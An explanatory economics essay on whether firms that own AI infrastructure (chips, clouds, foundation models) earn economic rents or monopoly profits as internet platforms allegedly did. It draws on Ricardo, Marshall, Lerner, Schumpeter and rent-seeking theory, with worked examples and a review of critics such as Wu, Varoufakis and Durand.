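# Rents and monopoly power in digital infrastructure: does AI differ from the internet and its platforms?

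## The layers of the internet and of AI, and who owns them

Digital infrastructure is the equipment, software and services that other businesses need to operate online. It ranges from undersea cables to AI models that draft letters and write computer code. Private companies own most of it.

A shop that sells bicycle parts has paid several of these owners for services it could not easily do without. In the late 1990s it paid a telephone or cable company for an internet connection. By the 2010s it was also paying Amazon a commission on each sale and Google for advertisements, because customers had begun to look there. In 2026 it uses an AI model to answer customers' questions and pays by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word.

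Critics of the technology industry say the platforms won customers with low prices and open access, then charged far more than the service cost once those customers depended on it, and they expect the owners of AI to do the same. Others answer that several firms sell AI models of similar quality, that prices are falling, and that a price well above running costs may only repay a very large investment. According to *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026), who ends up with the money depends on how interchangeable AI models become and how much capital it takes to build one, and neither is settled.

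### The internet's layers

Engineers describe the internet as a stack of layers. Each layer relies on the one below it, and a different company can supply each.

The physical lines are the bottom layer. Long-distance fibre, on land and under the sea, forms the backbone, and access lines cover the last stretch to a home or office. Most owners are telephone and cable companies, such as AT&T, Verizon and Comcast in the United States and Deutsche Telekom, Orange and BT in Europe. The US government paid for much of the early backbone and left it to commercial carriers in 1995. Google and Meta have since invested in their own undersea cables.

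The layer above the lines consists of protocols, the rules computers follow to exchange data. TCP/IP governs how machines cut data into packets and deliver them, and HTTP governs how a browser asks for a web page. Nobody owns these rules. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a largely volunteer body, publishes many of the most important ones, and anyone may build on them without paying a fee.

Cloud computing is a later layer. Cloud companies fill warehouses with computers and rent out processing and storage, so businesses don't have to buy their own machines. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the largest.

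Platforms are the layer most people see: Google's search engine, Amazon's marketplace, Apple's App Store, Meta's Facebook and Instagram. A platform brings groups together, such as buyers and sellers, and its owner usually earns a commission or sells advertising. Most of these companies began without any access lines, and they never owned the protocols. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), the text of an address to a meeting at the European Parliament, argues that open standards let anyone with an idea launch a product, and that the companies that grew dominant "used openness as a ladder for themselves" and then pulled it up. That is a critic's account of their motives. The protocols have stayed open, and the closing described in the address happened in the platform layer.

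### AI's layers

A foundation model is a large AI model that a business can adapt to many uses. During training, the developer's computers process an enormous body of text and other data, adjusting billions of numerical settings (the parameters, or weights) until the model predicts that data well. Further rounds of training teach it to follow instructions. Inference is the use of the finished model, when chips run a customer's request through those settings and produce an answer one token at a time. The developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference on every request.

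Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, sort companies in the AI supply chain into five layers: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026, *Global giants in the AI supply chain*).

**Chips.** Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips, called GPUs because they descend from graphics processors. AMD sells competing ones, while Google and Amazon design their own, the TPU and the Trainium. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures almost all AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI. TSMC buys its most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, from ASML of the Netherlands, the only firm that makes them. The chips also need fast memory, which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in Korea and Micron in the United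 States.

Narechania (2025), in *The AI Technology Stack*, puts Nvidia, TSMC and ASML in one highly concentrated layer, but they barely compete with one another. An Nvidia chip depends on all three, so the layer is better thought of as a chain of separate markets, several of which have a single dominant supplier. The boundaries between these markets may move. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post from November, relays a report that TSMC, at Nvidia's request, is considering making advanced memory because it is so scarce.

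**Data centres and clouds.** The internet's stack and AI's overlap here, and the same companies lead in both. The market analysts Synergy Research Group estimate that in the third quarter of 2026 Amazon took 26% of world spending on cloud infrastructure services, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, with Oracle and Alibaba on 4% each (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Among the newcomers, SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI earlier in the year, had 3%, while Anthropic and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, had 2% each.

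Those shares cover all cloud services, from payroll databases to AI models. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's computing power from AI chips at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The figure is approximate because the data omit some owners. Meta is absent from the cloud ranking because it has bought chips mainly for its own use. Hyperscalers are the few companies that run cloud data centres at the largest scale, and the industry most often uses the term for Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

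**Data.** Developers train models on public and private text, images, audio and video. Ownership is spread among publishers, websites and ordinary users, but *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) points out that large technology companies control much of what people generate online, including searches, emails, photos and videos. Other owners have begun to restrict access to their data. By one count the paper cites, 79% of American news sites had blocked the programs that OpenAI uses to collect text.

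**Foundation models.** The leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the GPT, Claude and Gemini models. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annual revenue run rate at over $40 billion in August 2026 and cites a report of $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July. A run rate scales up recent sales to a full year. xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are among the developers behind the leading three.

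The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counted 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. This count gives a firm with a handful of customers the same weight as OpenAI. The number of developers whose models offer the best quality available at their price is a more informative measure. It rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and a model usually holds such a position for only a few months.

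Some developers publish their models' weights, as Meta did with its Llama models and Alibaba has with many of its Qwen models. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run these open-weight models without asking the developer's permission for each use. Customers can also rent them from whichever cloud offers them most cheaply. Closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer or its partners, still have about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, according to research that Brookings cites. Part of the gap between those percentages exists because the developer of an open-weight model may earn nothing when somebody else runs it.

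**Applications.** These are the products people use, such as the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chatbots, Microsoft's Copilot, the AI features in Tencent's messaging service WeChat, and many smaller tools for lawyers, doctors or programmers. A small application firm rarely trains a foundation model. It sends requests to one through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another, and pays by the token. The bicycle shop's assistant works this way, probably through a software company that adds its own charge.

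### Firms at several layers

Alphabet, Google's parent, designs chips, runs a cloud, holds vast stores of data, trains Gemini, and puts it into a search engine and a phone operating system that billions of people already use. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Alphabet also held more AI computing power than any other company, most of it on its own TPUs. Amazon and Microsoft operate across a similar range of layers, as does Alibaba, which has its own cloud, Qwen models and an inference chip.

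Frost and colleagues measured how many of the five layers the big listed American firms sell into, using a language model to classify the business descriptions in their annual filings. The average firm sold into about two layers in the early 2000s and now sells into between three and four. The method records only whether a firm is present in a layer, which is much weaker than having market power there. Nvidia, for instance, publishes AI models, but hardly anyone would call it a rival to OpenAI. TSMC, ASML and SK Hynix each keep to one layer but are very hard to replace there.

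OpenAI and Anthropic started at the model layer and also have applications, but they depend on other companies for most of the layers below. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long cloud contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026; it spent $433 million in all of 2023. Some of the suppliers are also shareholders. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic. Alphabet therefore rents chips to a company that it partly owns and that competes with its Gemini models.

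### Why the pricing is hard

A cable network and an AI model have similar cost structures. Both have high fixed costs, which stay the same however much the firm sells, and most of the money is spent before the first customer pays. The marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more unit, is then low. A cost is sunk if the firm cannot recover it by selling what it bought. A company can resell its chips, but it can hardly resell the trench it dug for a cable or the electricity it used in a training run.

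Korinek and Vipra divide the costs of AI into a large fixed cost of training the basic model, a smaller fixed cost of adapting it to each area of use, and a low variable cost of inference. That variable cost is still higher than for a search engine or a social network, which can serve one more visitor for almost nothing, because every answer from an AI model uses time on an expensive chip. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of output from GPT-4o, which was close to its inference cost according to an estimate Korinek and Vipra give.

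Prices have since fallen by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, according to the OECD's quality-adjusted index. A customer's bill may not fall, however, because AI agents work through a task in many steps and use far more tokens than a chatbot does to answer a question.

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model, and each million tokens then costs it $1 in chip time and electricity. Customers buy 500 million lots of a million tokens before a better model replaces this one. For simplicity, demand is the same at all the prices below, and the developer has no other costs.

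| Price per million tokens | Revenue | Cost of inference | Gross margin | Profit after training | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 0% | −$1 billion | −200% |
| $3 | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 67% | 0 | 0% |
| $4 | $2 billion | $0.5 billion | 75% | $0.5 billion | 25% |

If the developer charges only marginal cost, it never recovers the $1 billion, however much it sells, because each extra lot brings in $1 and costs $1. It must charge $3 per lot to break even. A developer with twice the sales could break even at $2, because it would spread the training cost over twice as many tokens.

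The position is worse if a rival has trained an equally good model. Both companies have already spent their billion, and each would rather cut its price to $2 than lose the customer, then to $1.50, and so on towards $1. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Korinek and Vipra thought the market for leading models was close to it in late 2024, when many observers believed prices barely covered variable costs.

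In the table, gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of supplying what the firm sold, which here is the cost of inference. Operating margin is the share left after also subtracting the other costs of running the business, including research and training. In the middle row, the developer charges three times its marginal cost and has a gross margin of 67%, but makes no operating profit.

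## Economic rent, monopoly profit and rent-seeking

Whether the developer's break-even price of $3 contains a rent depends on which costs count and what "rent" means. An economic rent is a payment to the owner of something beyond what is needed to bring it into use or keep it there. Scarcity, past investment, monopoly and innovation can all produce income that looks like rent. People also spend money trying to obtain such income, which economists call rent-seeking.

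### Scarcity rent

Ricardo, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), used "rent" only for what a farmer pays for "the original and indestructible powers of the soil". He imagined three grades of land that yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn (a quarter is an old measure of grain) for the same labour and capital. While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays to use it. Once a growing population needs the second grade as well, a farmer does equally well growing 90 quarters on second-grade land, which is still free, or 100 on the best land and handing over 10. The owner of the best land can therefore charge 10. When the third grade comes into use, the rent on the best land rises to 20 and the owner of second-grade land can charge 10.

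Landlords can collect higher rents without doing anything themselves. The price of corn depends on the cost of growing it on the worst land in use, which pays no rent, so Ricardo concluded that high corn prices cause rent and not the other way round. If every landlord gave up all their rent, the price of corn would stay the same and tenants would keep the money.

### Quasi-rent

Given time, people can make more of most things, but not more land. Marshall, in *Principles of Economics*, explored why this matters by imagining a shower of meteoric stones, harder than diamonds and very useful in industry. If the stones never wear out and nobody can find any more, the owners' income is a rent in Ricardo's sense. If the stones are brittle and anyone can quickly fetch replacements at a steady cost, the income stays close to ordinary interest on that cost.

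Most equipment lies somewhere between. It lasts for years and takes time to replace, so for a while its owners can earn far more or far less than they expected when they bought it. Marshall used the term quasi-rent for the income above running costs that repays an investment already made. The owner of a printing press will keep it running in the short run as long as the price of printing covers wages, paper and power, but nobody orders a new press without expecting to earn more than that. Marshall gave submarine telegraphy, which used undersea cables, as an example of an industry where the cost of investment far exceeds running costs.

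He used taxes to show why the distinction matters. A tax on the irreplaceable stones falls entirely on their owners and doesn't change how people use them. A tax on printing presses also falls on the owners at first, since the presses already exist. But as the presses wear out, printers order fewer new ones, and the price of printing rises until it covers the tax. This can take years, so a government may be slow to discover that it has mistaken a quasi-rent for a scarcity rent.

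### Monopoly profit and the Lerner index

Marshall pointed out that if one owner held all the stones and used them all fully, the income would be the same scarcity rent that many competing owners would have earned. Unlike the rent on Ricardo's cornfields, monopoly profit comes from raising the product's price, which the owner does by holding back some of the supply. Customers who still buy pay more, and others go without something they would have bought at a price equal to its cost. Economists call the second effect deadweight loss because nobody gains what those customers lose.

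The usual measure of this power over price is the Lerner index, which the economist Abba Lerner proposed in 1934:

L = (P − MC) / P

P is the price and MC is the marginal cost. The index is zero when they are equal. The developer charging $3 for tokens that cost it $1 has an index of 0.67, the same as its gross margin.

A firm maximises profit by expanding until the last unit adds as much to revenue as to cost. If a 1% price rise would lose it e% of its sales, this happens when P(1 − 1/e) = MC, where P is price and MC is marginal cost. The Lerner index, L = (P − MC)/P, therefore equals 1/e. If a 1% price rise would lose the firm 2% of its sales, it charges twice its marginal cost and has an index of 0.5.

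In *The Lerner Index of Monopoly Power*, Elzinga and Mills describe a 1995 case in which the US Department of Justice argued that Kodak had market power in photographic film. The department's economist estimated that e, the elasticity of demand for Kodak's film, was 2, and the department inferred that Kodak was earning monopoly profits. The court disagreed, because Kodak had enormous expenses that its short-run marginal cost left out. Elzinga and Mills regard the omission of such expenses as the index's most important limitation. In software and pharmaceuticals, where firms spend most of the money up front, they think pricing at marginal cost is neither feasible nor desirable. Lerner himself accepted that a firm could have a positive index and no profit. He wanted to measure how far prices were from an ideal in which every buyer willing to cover the marginal cost gets the product.

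Critics of the platforms use a broader term, extraction. Interviewed in *How Corporations Trap Us Inside 'Convenience Cocoons'* (Cox, 2025), the law professor Tim Wu defines it as the power to take more money and value, including data, attention and time, than people would be willing to pay in a competitive market. This definition depends on which competitive price is used for comparison. If that price is marginal cost, every AI developer that charges enough to recover its training costs is extracting. If it is the lowest price at which firms would still build the product, the developer charging $3 extracts nothing and the one charging $4 extracts $1. The second comparison is more useful for products with high fixed costs, but it requires estimating what firms would have built at prices they never charged.

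### The innovator's profit and the losers' costs

Some profits exist because a firm did something first. Schumpeter's *The Theory of Economic Development* gives the example of the power loom. The first business to introduce it makes cloth more cheaply than the others, sells it near the old price and keeps the difference. Others then copy it, "first individuals and then whole crowds", until competition brings the price down to the new cost and the surplus is gone. Schumpeter applied the same reasoning to new products, new sources of supply and new ways of organising a business.

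He also insisted that the entrepreneur, as such, bears no risk. If the venture fails, the loss falls on whoever put up the capital. Measuring only the profits of successful innovators leaves out these losses.

In this example, four firms each spend $10 billion on research, knowing that only one will succeed and that each has an equal chance. The winner's gross profit is what it earns from the product before subtracting its research costs. The table excludes interest, and all figures are in billions of dollars.

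| Winner's gross profit | Winner's profit after research | Three losers together | All four together | Average result per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 25 | −30 | −5 | −1.25 |
| 40 | 30 | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 50 | −30 | 20 | 5 |

The winner seems to have a rent of $25 billion ex post (once the result is known), even in the top row. But entering that race was a losing bet ex ante (before anyone knew who would win), and firms that understood the odds would have stayed out. The bottom row is the only one in which the prize exceeds what was needed to bring all four firms into the race.

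### Rent-seeking

The same arithmetic applies when competitors seek a monopoly without offering anything new. In *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, Tullock (2003) recalls the puzzle that led him to this idea in the 1960s. Economists had begun to measure the harm from monopolies and kept finding that it was tiny, around 0.1% of American national product or less. They counted only the deadweight loss and treated the extra money customers paid as a transfer to the monopolist, which left society as a whole no poorer.

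Tullock objected that firms use up real resources to win such transfers. A firm will spend $99 to keep its rivals out if that gains it a monopoly worth $100, and proper accounts will show a profit of $1, though customers still pay the full $100. He compared this with theft, which only transfers property but leads thieves to spend time stealing and everyone else to buy locks. Three journals rejected the argument before a fourth published it in 1967.

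Krueger named rent-seeking in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), which studied countries that limited imports by licence. Some governments gave out licences for materials in proportion to factory capacity, so a manufacturer with idle machines could still gain by adding capacity. She estimated that all rents in India in 1964 were worth 7.3% of national income, with about 70% of that coming from import licences. For Turkey in 1968, she estimated that rents from import licences alone were worth about 15% of national product. The Turkish estimate came from a sample covering a tenth of imports. Krueger allowed wholesalers a 50% markup on the landed cost of the goods and attributed the rest of the wholesale price to the licence. These figures measure the value of the rents, which equals the waste only if people used up resources worth as much as the licences in competing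 for them. Krueger thought this likely but could not observe it directly.

Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, argued that firms competing for a monopoly will together spend its full value trying to win it. For example, ten firms with equal chances at a monopoly worth $1 million will each spend $100,000. Counting the transfer from consumers to monopolists as a social cost in this way raised an earlier estimate of monopoly's cost from 0.1% to 3.4% of national product. Posner didn't trust the new figure because the earlier study had identified monopolies by their high rates of return, and on his theory a firm that has paid for its monopoly should usually earn a normal return. His result also assumes that firms can keep entering the competition until no expected profit remains.

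A later model, known as Tullock's contest, fixes the number of rivals. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of everything the rivals spend. If it spends x, the others spend Y between them and the prize is V, its expected profit is Vx/(x + Y) − x. The firm stops spending when one more dollar adds just one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens where VY/(x + Y)² = 1. With n equal rivals, Y is (n − 1)x, and the equation gives

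x = (n − 1)V / n²

With four rivals and a prize of $40 billion, each firm spends $7.5 billion, for a total of $30 billion, and gains $2.5 billion on average. Two rivals would together spend half the prize, and ten would spend 90% of it. The total approaches Posner's higher figure as the number of rivals grows. When few firms can enter the race, each entrant can therefore expect a rent even before the winner is known.

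The formula is the same for a research race and a lobbying campaign, so it cannot be used to work out how much of the spending is wasted. Krueger's idle factories added nothing to output. In Posner's example, a regulator kept US airlines' fares above cost, and the airlines competed by improving their service until the extra profit was gone. Passengers valued the better service, but at less than it cost to provide. Posner accepted that a monopoly can be worth creating where the market would otherwise supply too little of something, which is the economic case for patents.

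Research can still involve waste, since three of the four firms in the table may have duplicated the winner's work. But failed projects train people and show others what to avoid, and the runner-up may sell a cheaper substitute. The way a government awards a prize also affects how much is wasted. Posner observed that applicants for an American television licence spent heavily on hearings to prove their merits. An auction would have turned much of that spending into a payment to the public.

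### Hard cases

Ricardo compared two equally fertile farms, one of which had good buildings, drains and fences. The extra that a tenant pays for the improved farm is a return on capital. Part of the rent on a city-centre shop is likewise a return on the building, and the part that reflects the location is scarcity rent. The present owner may gain little from that scarcity rent if the purchase price already included the value of the location. In that case an earlier owner took the rent and the present one earns an ordinary return. Marshall noticed that promoters exploited this by selling shares in a near-monopoly at inflated prices and later defending the business on the ground that its shareholders earned only a moderate return.

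Once an invention exists, whatever its patent adds to the price is monopoly profit. But the prospect of that profit may have led the inventor to fund the research, including the failures, so the same profit can also be a quasi-rent. If a government lengthens a patent after the inventor has finished the work, the extra years cannot have prompted the invention. The profit from those years is pure rent, and lobbying for the extension is rent-seeking.

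A scarce chip during a shortage is the middle case of Marshall's stones. New factories take years to build, so when demand jumps, anyone who already holds chips or the capacity to make them earns a quasi-rent until supply catches up. A cloud company that bought early may collect as much of this quasi-rent as the manufacturer. Either company's income becomes monopoly profit if it restricts supply to keep the price up, the cloud company by leaving chips idle or the manufacturer by delaying expansion. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a manufacturer is delaying for this reason or because it fears that demand won't fill a new factory.

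Suppose an app store takes a 30% commission on every sale. Some of that covers payment processing and the checking of apps, and some may repay the cost of developing the phone and its software. The rest is monopoly profit if developers have no other practical way to reach the phone's users. Buyers will probably pay part of the commission because it adds to the developer's marginal cost, whereas Ricardo argued that land rent does not raise the price of corn.

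A licensing scheme that caps the number of firms in a market creates monopoly profit for the licence holders. If they sell their licences at full value, the buyers earn ordinary returns, but customers still pay the higher price. A safety licence open to any competent firm is different, because meeting the standard is a cost of production. It becomes more like a cap when established firms help write rules that newcomers will struggle to afford.

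### Evidence that separates rent from a return

**Entry.** Elzinga and Mills reproduce a formula that the legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner used in 1981 for a dominant firm with many small rivals:

L = S / (e + f(1 − S))

S is the dominant firm's market share, e is the percentage by which total demand falls when the market price rises 1%, and f is the percentage by which the small rivals then increase their output. If a firm has 80% of the market and e is 1, its Lerner index is 0.8 when its rivals cannot expand at all and 0.2 when f is 15. So a firm with a large share has little power over price when others can expand quickly. The formula assumes identical products, so it suits crude oil better than chatbots.

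Entry by new firms is evidence against a rent when they add to supply, but firms can also enter a market without removing the rent. Krueger described governments that divided import licences among all the wholesalers who applied. Wholesalers kept entering until each was inefficiently small and earned only a normal return, but the total volume of imports did not change.

If a high margin persists long after competitors have had time to copy the product, something is probably keeping them out. But a company can also stay profitable by innovating repeatedly, and Schumpeter treated each innovation as a new enterprise. The margin on an ageing product is therefore better evidence that competitors are being kept out than the margin of the whole company.

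Economic rent has to be measured over the whole life of an investment. A firm that spends $10 billion and then receives $3 billion a year for five years appears to earn 30% in each year, but its return over the full period is a little over 15% a year. If investors require 10% for a project this risky, the surplus is worth about $1.4 billion when the investment is made. If they require 15%, there is almost none. The calculation has to include failed projects and start from the original outlay, not the price a later buyer paid. It also has to cover enough years, because, as Marshall noted, a sound firm may make 50% in one year to compensate for lean ones.

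An ordinary return does not rule out a monopoly. Posner describes a firm that spends $10 million to obtain one and writes the cost off at $1 million a year, so its accounts look normal throughout. To detect the monopoly, an investigator has to find out what the firm spent the $10 million on.

Suppose a second developer arrives with an equally good model, and the market has grown enough for each to sell as much as the first did alone. If the price falls from $4 to $3, both can still cover their training costs, so the lost dollar was rent. If it falls to $1, customers gain even more at first, but $2 of the cut was quasi-rent that the developers needed to recover their investment. The price cut alone does not show how much was rent and how much was quasi-rent. Better evidence comes when the models need replacing. Developers that can earn an ordinary return at the new price will pay to train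 another, while those that cannot will stop, merge or wait for prices to rise.

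## The argument that firms extract rents from foundational technologies

Several critics expect AI's owners to collect rents because they think the owners of earlier technologies did. They disagree about much else, but most of them rely on some form of this argument:

1. A foundational technology becomes indispensable to the people and businesses that use it.
2. A few firms gain control of some part of it.
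3. Those firms answer to investors, and they use their control to raise their take.
4. Neither competition nor the state removes that control in time.

So owners keep much of what the technology adds to the economy.

The argument depends heavily on the words "in time" and "much". Most successful firms can keep prices above cost for a while, but most eventually lose that ability. If the first firm in a market earned high profits for only a few years, those would be the innovator's profits that Schumpeter described, whereas the critics mean profits that are larger and last longer.

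### Who makes the argument

*The Age of Extraction*, by the law professor Tim Wu (2025), makes the most direct version of this argument, applying it to digital platforms and placing it in historical context. According to the summary in *Tim Wu, The Age of Extraction* (Kim, 2026), a platform first creates value by matching buyers with sellers, supplying information and trust, and helping small businesses operate. Later it buys its rivals and squeezes the businesses that have come to depend on it. Wu's examples include IBM and AT&T as well as Amazon, whose fees he says rose from about 19% of a seller's revenue in 2014 to over 50% by 2023.

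A review in Washington Monthly quotes Wu as saying that the AI market seems "headed in the direction of reinforcing" the same companies' advantage, because they own or finance the leading developers and control the products through which people reach AI. He also told Cox that emotional attachment to a chatbot could become a way to keep customers from leaving.

In *Rentier Capitalism* (2020), a study of the British economy, the geographer Brett Christophers defines rent more broadly, as income from controlling a scarce asset where competition is limited or absent. He counts platforms among these assets, along with land, finance, natural resources, patents, infrastructure and outsourcing contracts. The book predates ChatGPT, but its definition would cover a chip design or a model's weights if there were few rivals. The definition applies whether or not the income exceeds what was needed to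 create the asset. A developer with no rivals that only breaks even would therefore collect rent under Christophers's definition but no economic rent.

The economist Mariana Mazzucato is more concerned with who contributed to a technology's development. In *The Value of Everything* (2018) she distinguishes creating value from extracting it, and she has long argued that public money paid for much of the research behind the technology industry's products. If so, the owners' reward may be out of proportion to their contribution even if they face some competition. With Tim O'Reilly and Ilan Strauss she has developed a theory of the rents that platforms earn by controlling what users see, and she and Strauss have warned that AI products could come to generate rents in the same way.

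Cecilia Rikap, who studies the political economy of technology, argues that the asset these firms control is knowledge. In her account, universities, start-ups and client companies contribute to research that a few firms turn into their own property, which gives those firms what she calls an intellectual monopoly. Her book *The Rulers* draws on 112 interviews at the world's largest firms and on data about patents, acquisitions, venture capital and AI conferences, according to Verso's page for the book. It names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as "cloud hegemons", and almost all other firms must pay them "intellectual rents" to compete, according to Jacobin's *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy* (2026). AI is central to Rikap's argument. In a 2025 talk, *Who rules the AI age?*, she argued that leading companies in other industries now need digital technologies to exercise their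 own power.

Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, thinks the change is big enough to have ended capitalism. "Profit drives capitalism, rent drove feudalism," he said in WIRED's *Welcome to the Age of Technofeudalism* (2024). He calls the new source of rent cloud capital: the algorithms, data centres and cables used to learn what people want and steer what they buy. In *Big Tech are the new Soviets* (2025), he describes a shopper looking for an espresso machine on Amazon. The algorithm estimates what the shopper will pay and recommends machines accordingly, and the manufacturer gives Amazon a large cut because its product would otherwise disappear from the top results. He argues that this power to steer people grows as AI improves, and that this is why investors value the companies so highly. In ZNetwork's *The Marxist Case for the Technofeudal Hypothesis*, he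 lists the idea that medieval society has come back among the misunderstandings of his view.

The economist Cédric Durand published a book on techno-feudalism in 2020, before Varoufakis's, and his version is more cautious. Durand (2022), in *Scouting capital's frontiers*, compares a platform's income to a road toll, a charge for access that the user cannot avoid. He accepts that workers today produce together on an enormous scale, unlike medieval peasants on small plots. He applies the feudal comparison only to the way the surplus is taken and to the mixing of economic and political power. Durand (2025), in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?*, sees a race in AI for "the equipment of capture": data centres, satellite networks and marketplaces for cloud services.

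### An indispensable technology and a replaceable supplier

A business can depend on a technology without depending on any particular supplier of it. Everyone needs food, but most farmers have little power over its price. Suppose a law firm values one developer's AI model at $1,000 a month and a rival's at $950. The first developer can charge at most $50 more than the rival, however badly the firm needs AI. If the rival sells near cost, the law firm keeps nearly all of the benefit.

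The critics answer that customers become more dependent on a supplier the more they use it. Wu concedes to Cox that anyone can leave Amazon, but says small frictions, such as typing in a card number or opening a new account, make a huge difference. Jacobin reports that most of the companies and states that tried to bypass the three big clouds gave up because of the cost and the risk of falling behind technologically.

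If changing supplier is costly, the present supplier can charge extra up to the amount a customer would lose by moving. But a customer who would fall behind by leaving is staying partly because the product is better, so some of the payment is for quality that a competitor could in principle match. Measuring the rent would require comparing the bill with the cost of providing a service that good, and a count of customers who gave up trying to leave does not provide that comparison.

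### Control by a few firms

Barnett (2026) disputes that AI has fallen under anyone's control. He argues that the large platforms face strong competition from each other, as several can offer products at every layer, and from specialists that are better at one layer. He sees little basis for antitrust action at this stage. The Chinese developer DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how quickly a newcomer can upset expectations. Varoufakis himself wrote that it had changed the global AI landscape within a week and caused $1 trillion of losses on American stock markets.

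In *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022), the technology critic Evgeny Morozov makes a related objection about search. He points out that Google doesn't own the web pages it lists, so another company with enough money could build its own index. A Berlin start-up couldn't afford to, but SoftBank, a Japanese investor with a $100 billion fund, might. Morozov argues that high entry costs should not be mistaken for rent, though he agrees that rent is worth discussing for Google's stores of data.

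Durand replies that scale can keep out all but a handful of firms, especially when a rival needs both the data and the data centres. This barrier is real, but it protects a high price only up to the level at which one of those firms would find it worthwhile to enter. When three or four companies can afford to enter, prices depend on whether they compete hard with each other. Jacobin's headline calls the three cloud companies a cartel. Their combined market share shows that customers have few large suppliers, but it is not evidence that those suppliers restrain competition with one another, as a cartel must.

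A better reply is that a firm may control the cloud services around AI models even when the models themselves compete. ProMarket describes Microsoft's Foundry, a catalogue of more than 11,000 AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek and others. Customers can switch freely among them, but the surrounding tools and billing stay with Microsoft's cloud, so Microsoft earns money whichever model they choose. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues more generally in *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* that developers need more and more computing power, and that the companies renting it out are best placed to profit. Competition among models weakens the argument that model developers extract rents, but not the argument that cloud providers do, which needs its own evidence.

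### Raising the take

Wu uses the term "extraction imperative" to mean that business leaders see it as their job to get as much money out of people as their power allows. Few economists would dispute this as a rough account of what shareholders want, but a firm with such power often does better by keeping prices down. Durand explains that a digital service improves as more people use it, so its owner lets them in free or on attractive terms. He notes that Amazon and Uber took many years to make a profit. Google's founders told investors in 2004 that they would do good things for the world even if it meant giving up some short-term gains.

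In Wu's account this generosity is the first stage, and extraction follows once customers cannot easily leave. The sequence is plausible and fits Amazon, but the argument is hard to test while prices are low, because it is consistent with both low and high prices. To be useful, the theory has to predict when extraction will begin. The natural prediction is that prices rise or quality falls once customers have fewer alternatives, without a matching rise in costs. Washington Monthly's reviewer, who shares many of Wu's concerns, complains that the book offers little evidence beyond Amazon and leaves out obvious candidates such as Apple's commission on app sales.

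Low AI prices in 2026 are therefore weak evidence for either side's forecast. Stronger evidence would be a developer charging established customers more than new ones for the same model, or raising the price of an old model that many businesses have built into their software.

### Landlords and capitalists

Morozov's larger objection is to describing technology companies as landlords. In the Marxist account that he and Durand share, a feudal lord took part of the peasants' harvest by law or force and had little reason to improve how they farmed, whereas a capitalist has to invest because a competitor who produces more cheaply will take the business. Durand had drawn on the economist Duncan Foley, who compares the owner of intellectual property to the owner of a waterfall, who "need not lift a finger" to share in what others produce.

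Morozov asks why owners who collect rents would spend so much. Alphabet's research and development budget rose from $16.6 billion in 2017 to $27.5 billion in 2020. Amazon spent $42.7 billion in 2020 and employed over a million people. In his view, Google makes a product (search results) and sells advertising beside it. In music streaming, he sees the record labels as the rentiers and Spotify as an ordinary capitalist firm that buys licences and turns them into something listeners want.

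Morozov returned to the subject in August 2025 with figures from the AI boom, and Durand summarises his case before answering it. Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure that year, and they were fighting price wars over AI services. Morozov compared the cloud to the industrial equipment that Siemens sells. Other companies buy it because they need it for production, so he saw their payments as ordinary purchases rather than feudal tribute.

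Durand replies that lords invested too. They spent heavily on fortifications, wars and lavish parties to outdo one another, and none of it made the land more fertile. This is a fair reply, and close to Tullock's point that firms use up real resources competing for a rent. A large budget shows that a company wants something badly. Some of the money may go on a better product and some on keeping rivals out, and a data centre can do both.

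Durand's second answer is less convincing. He argues that if the technology companies were driving growth as capitalists should, the wider economy would show it. Instead, across the euro area, Britain and the United States, private investment net of depreciation collapsed after 2008 and had not recovered by 2024, while productivity growth had been slowing since the mid-1990s. Durand thinks digital tolls reduce what other businesses can profitably invest. He accepts that inequality, finance and government policy also matter, but says the figures are enough to refute Morozov. They aren't, because productivity growth began slowing before Google existed, and a weak economy is compatible with a vigorous technology industry that is too small or too new to lift the rest.

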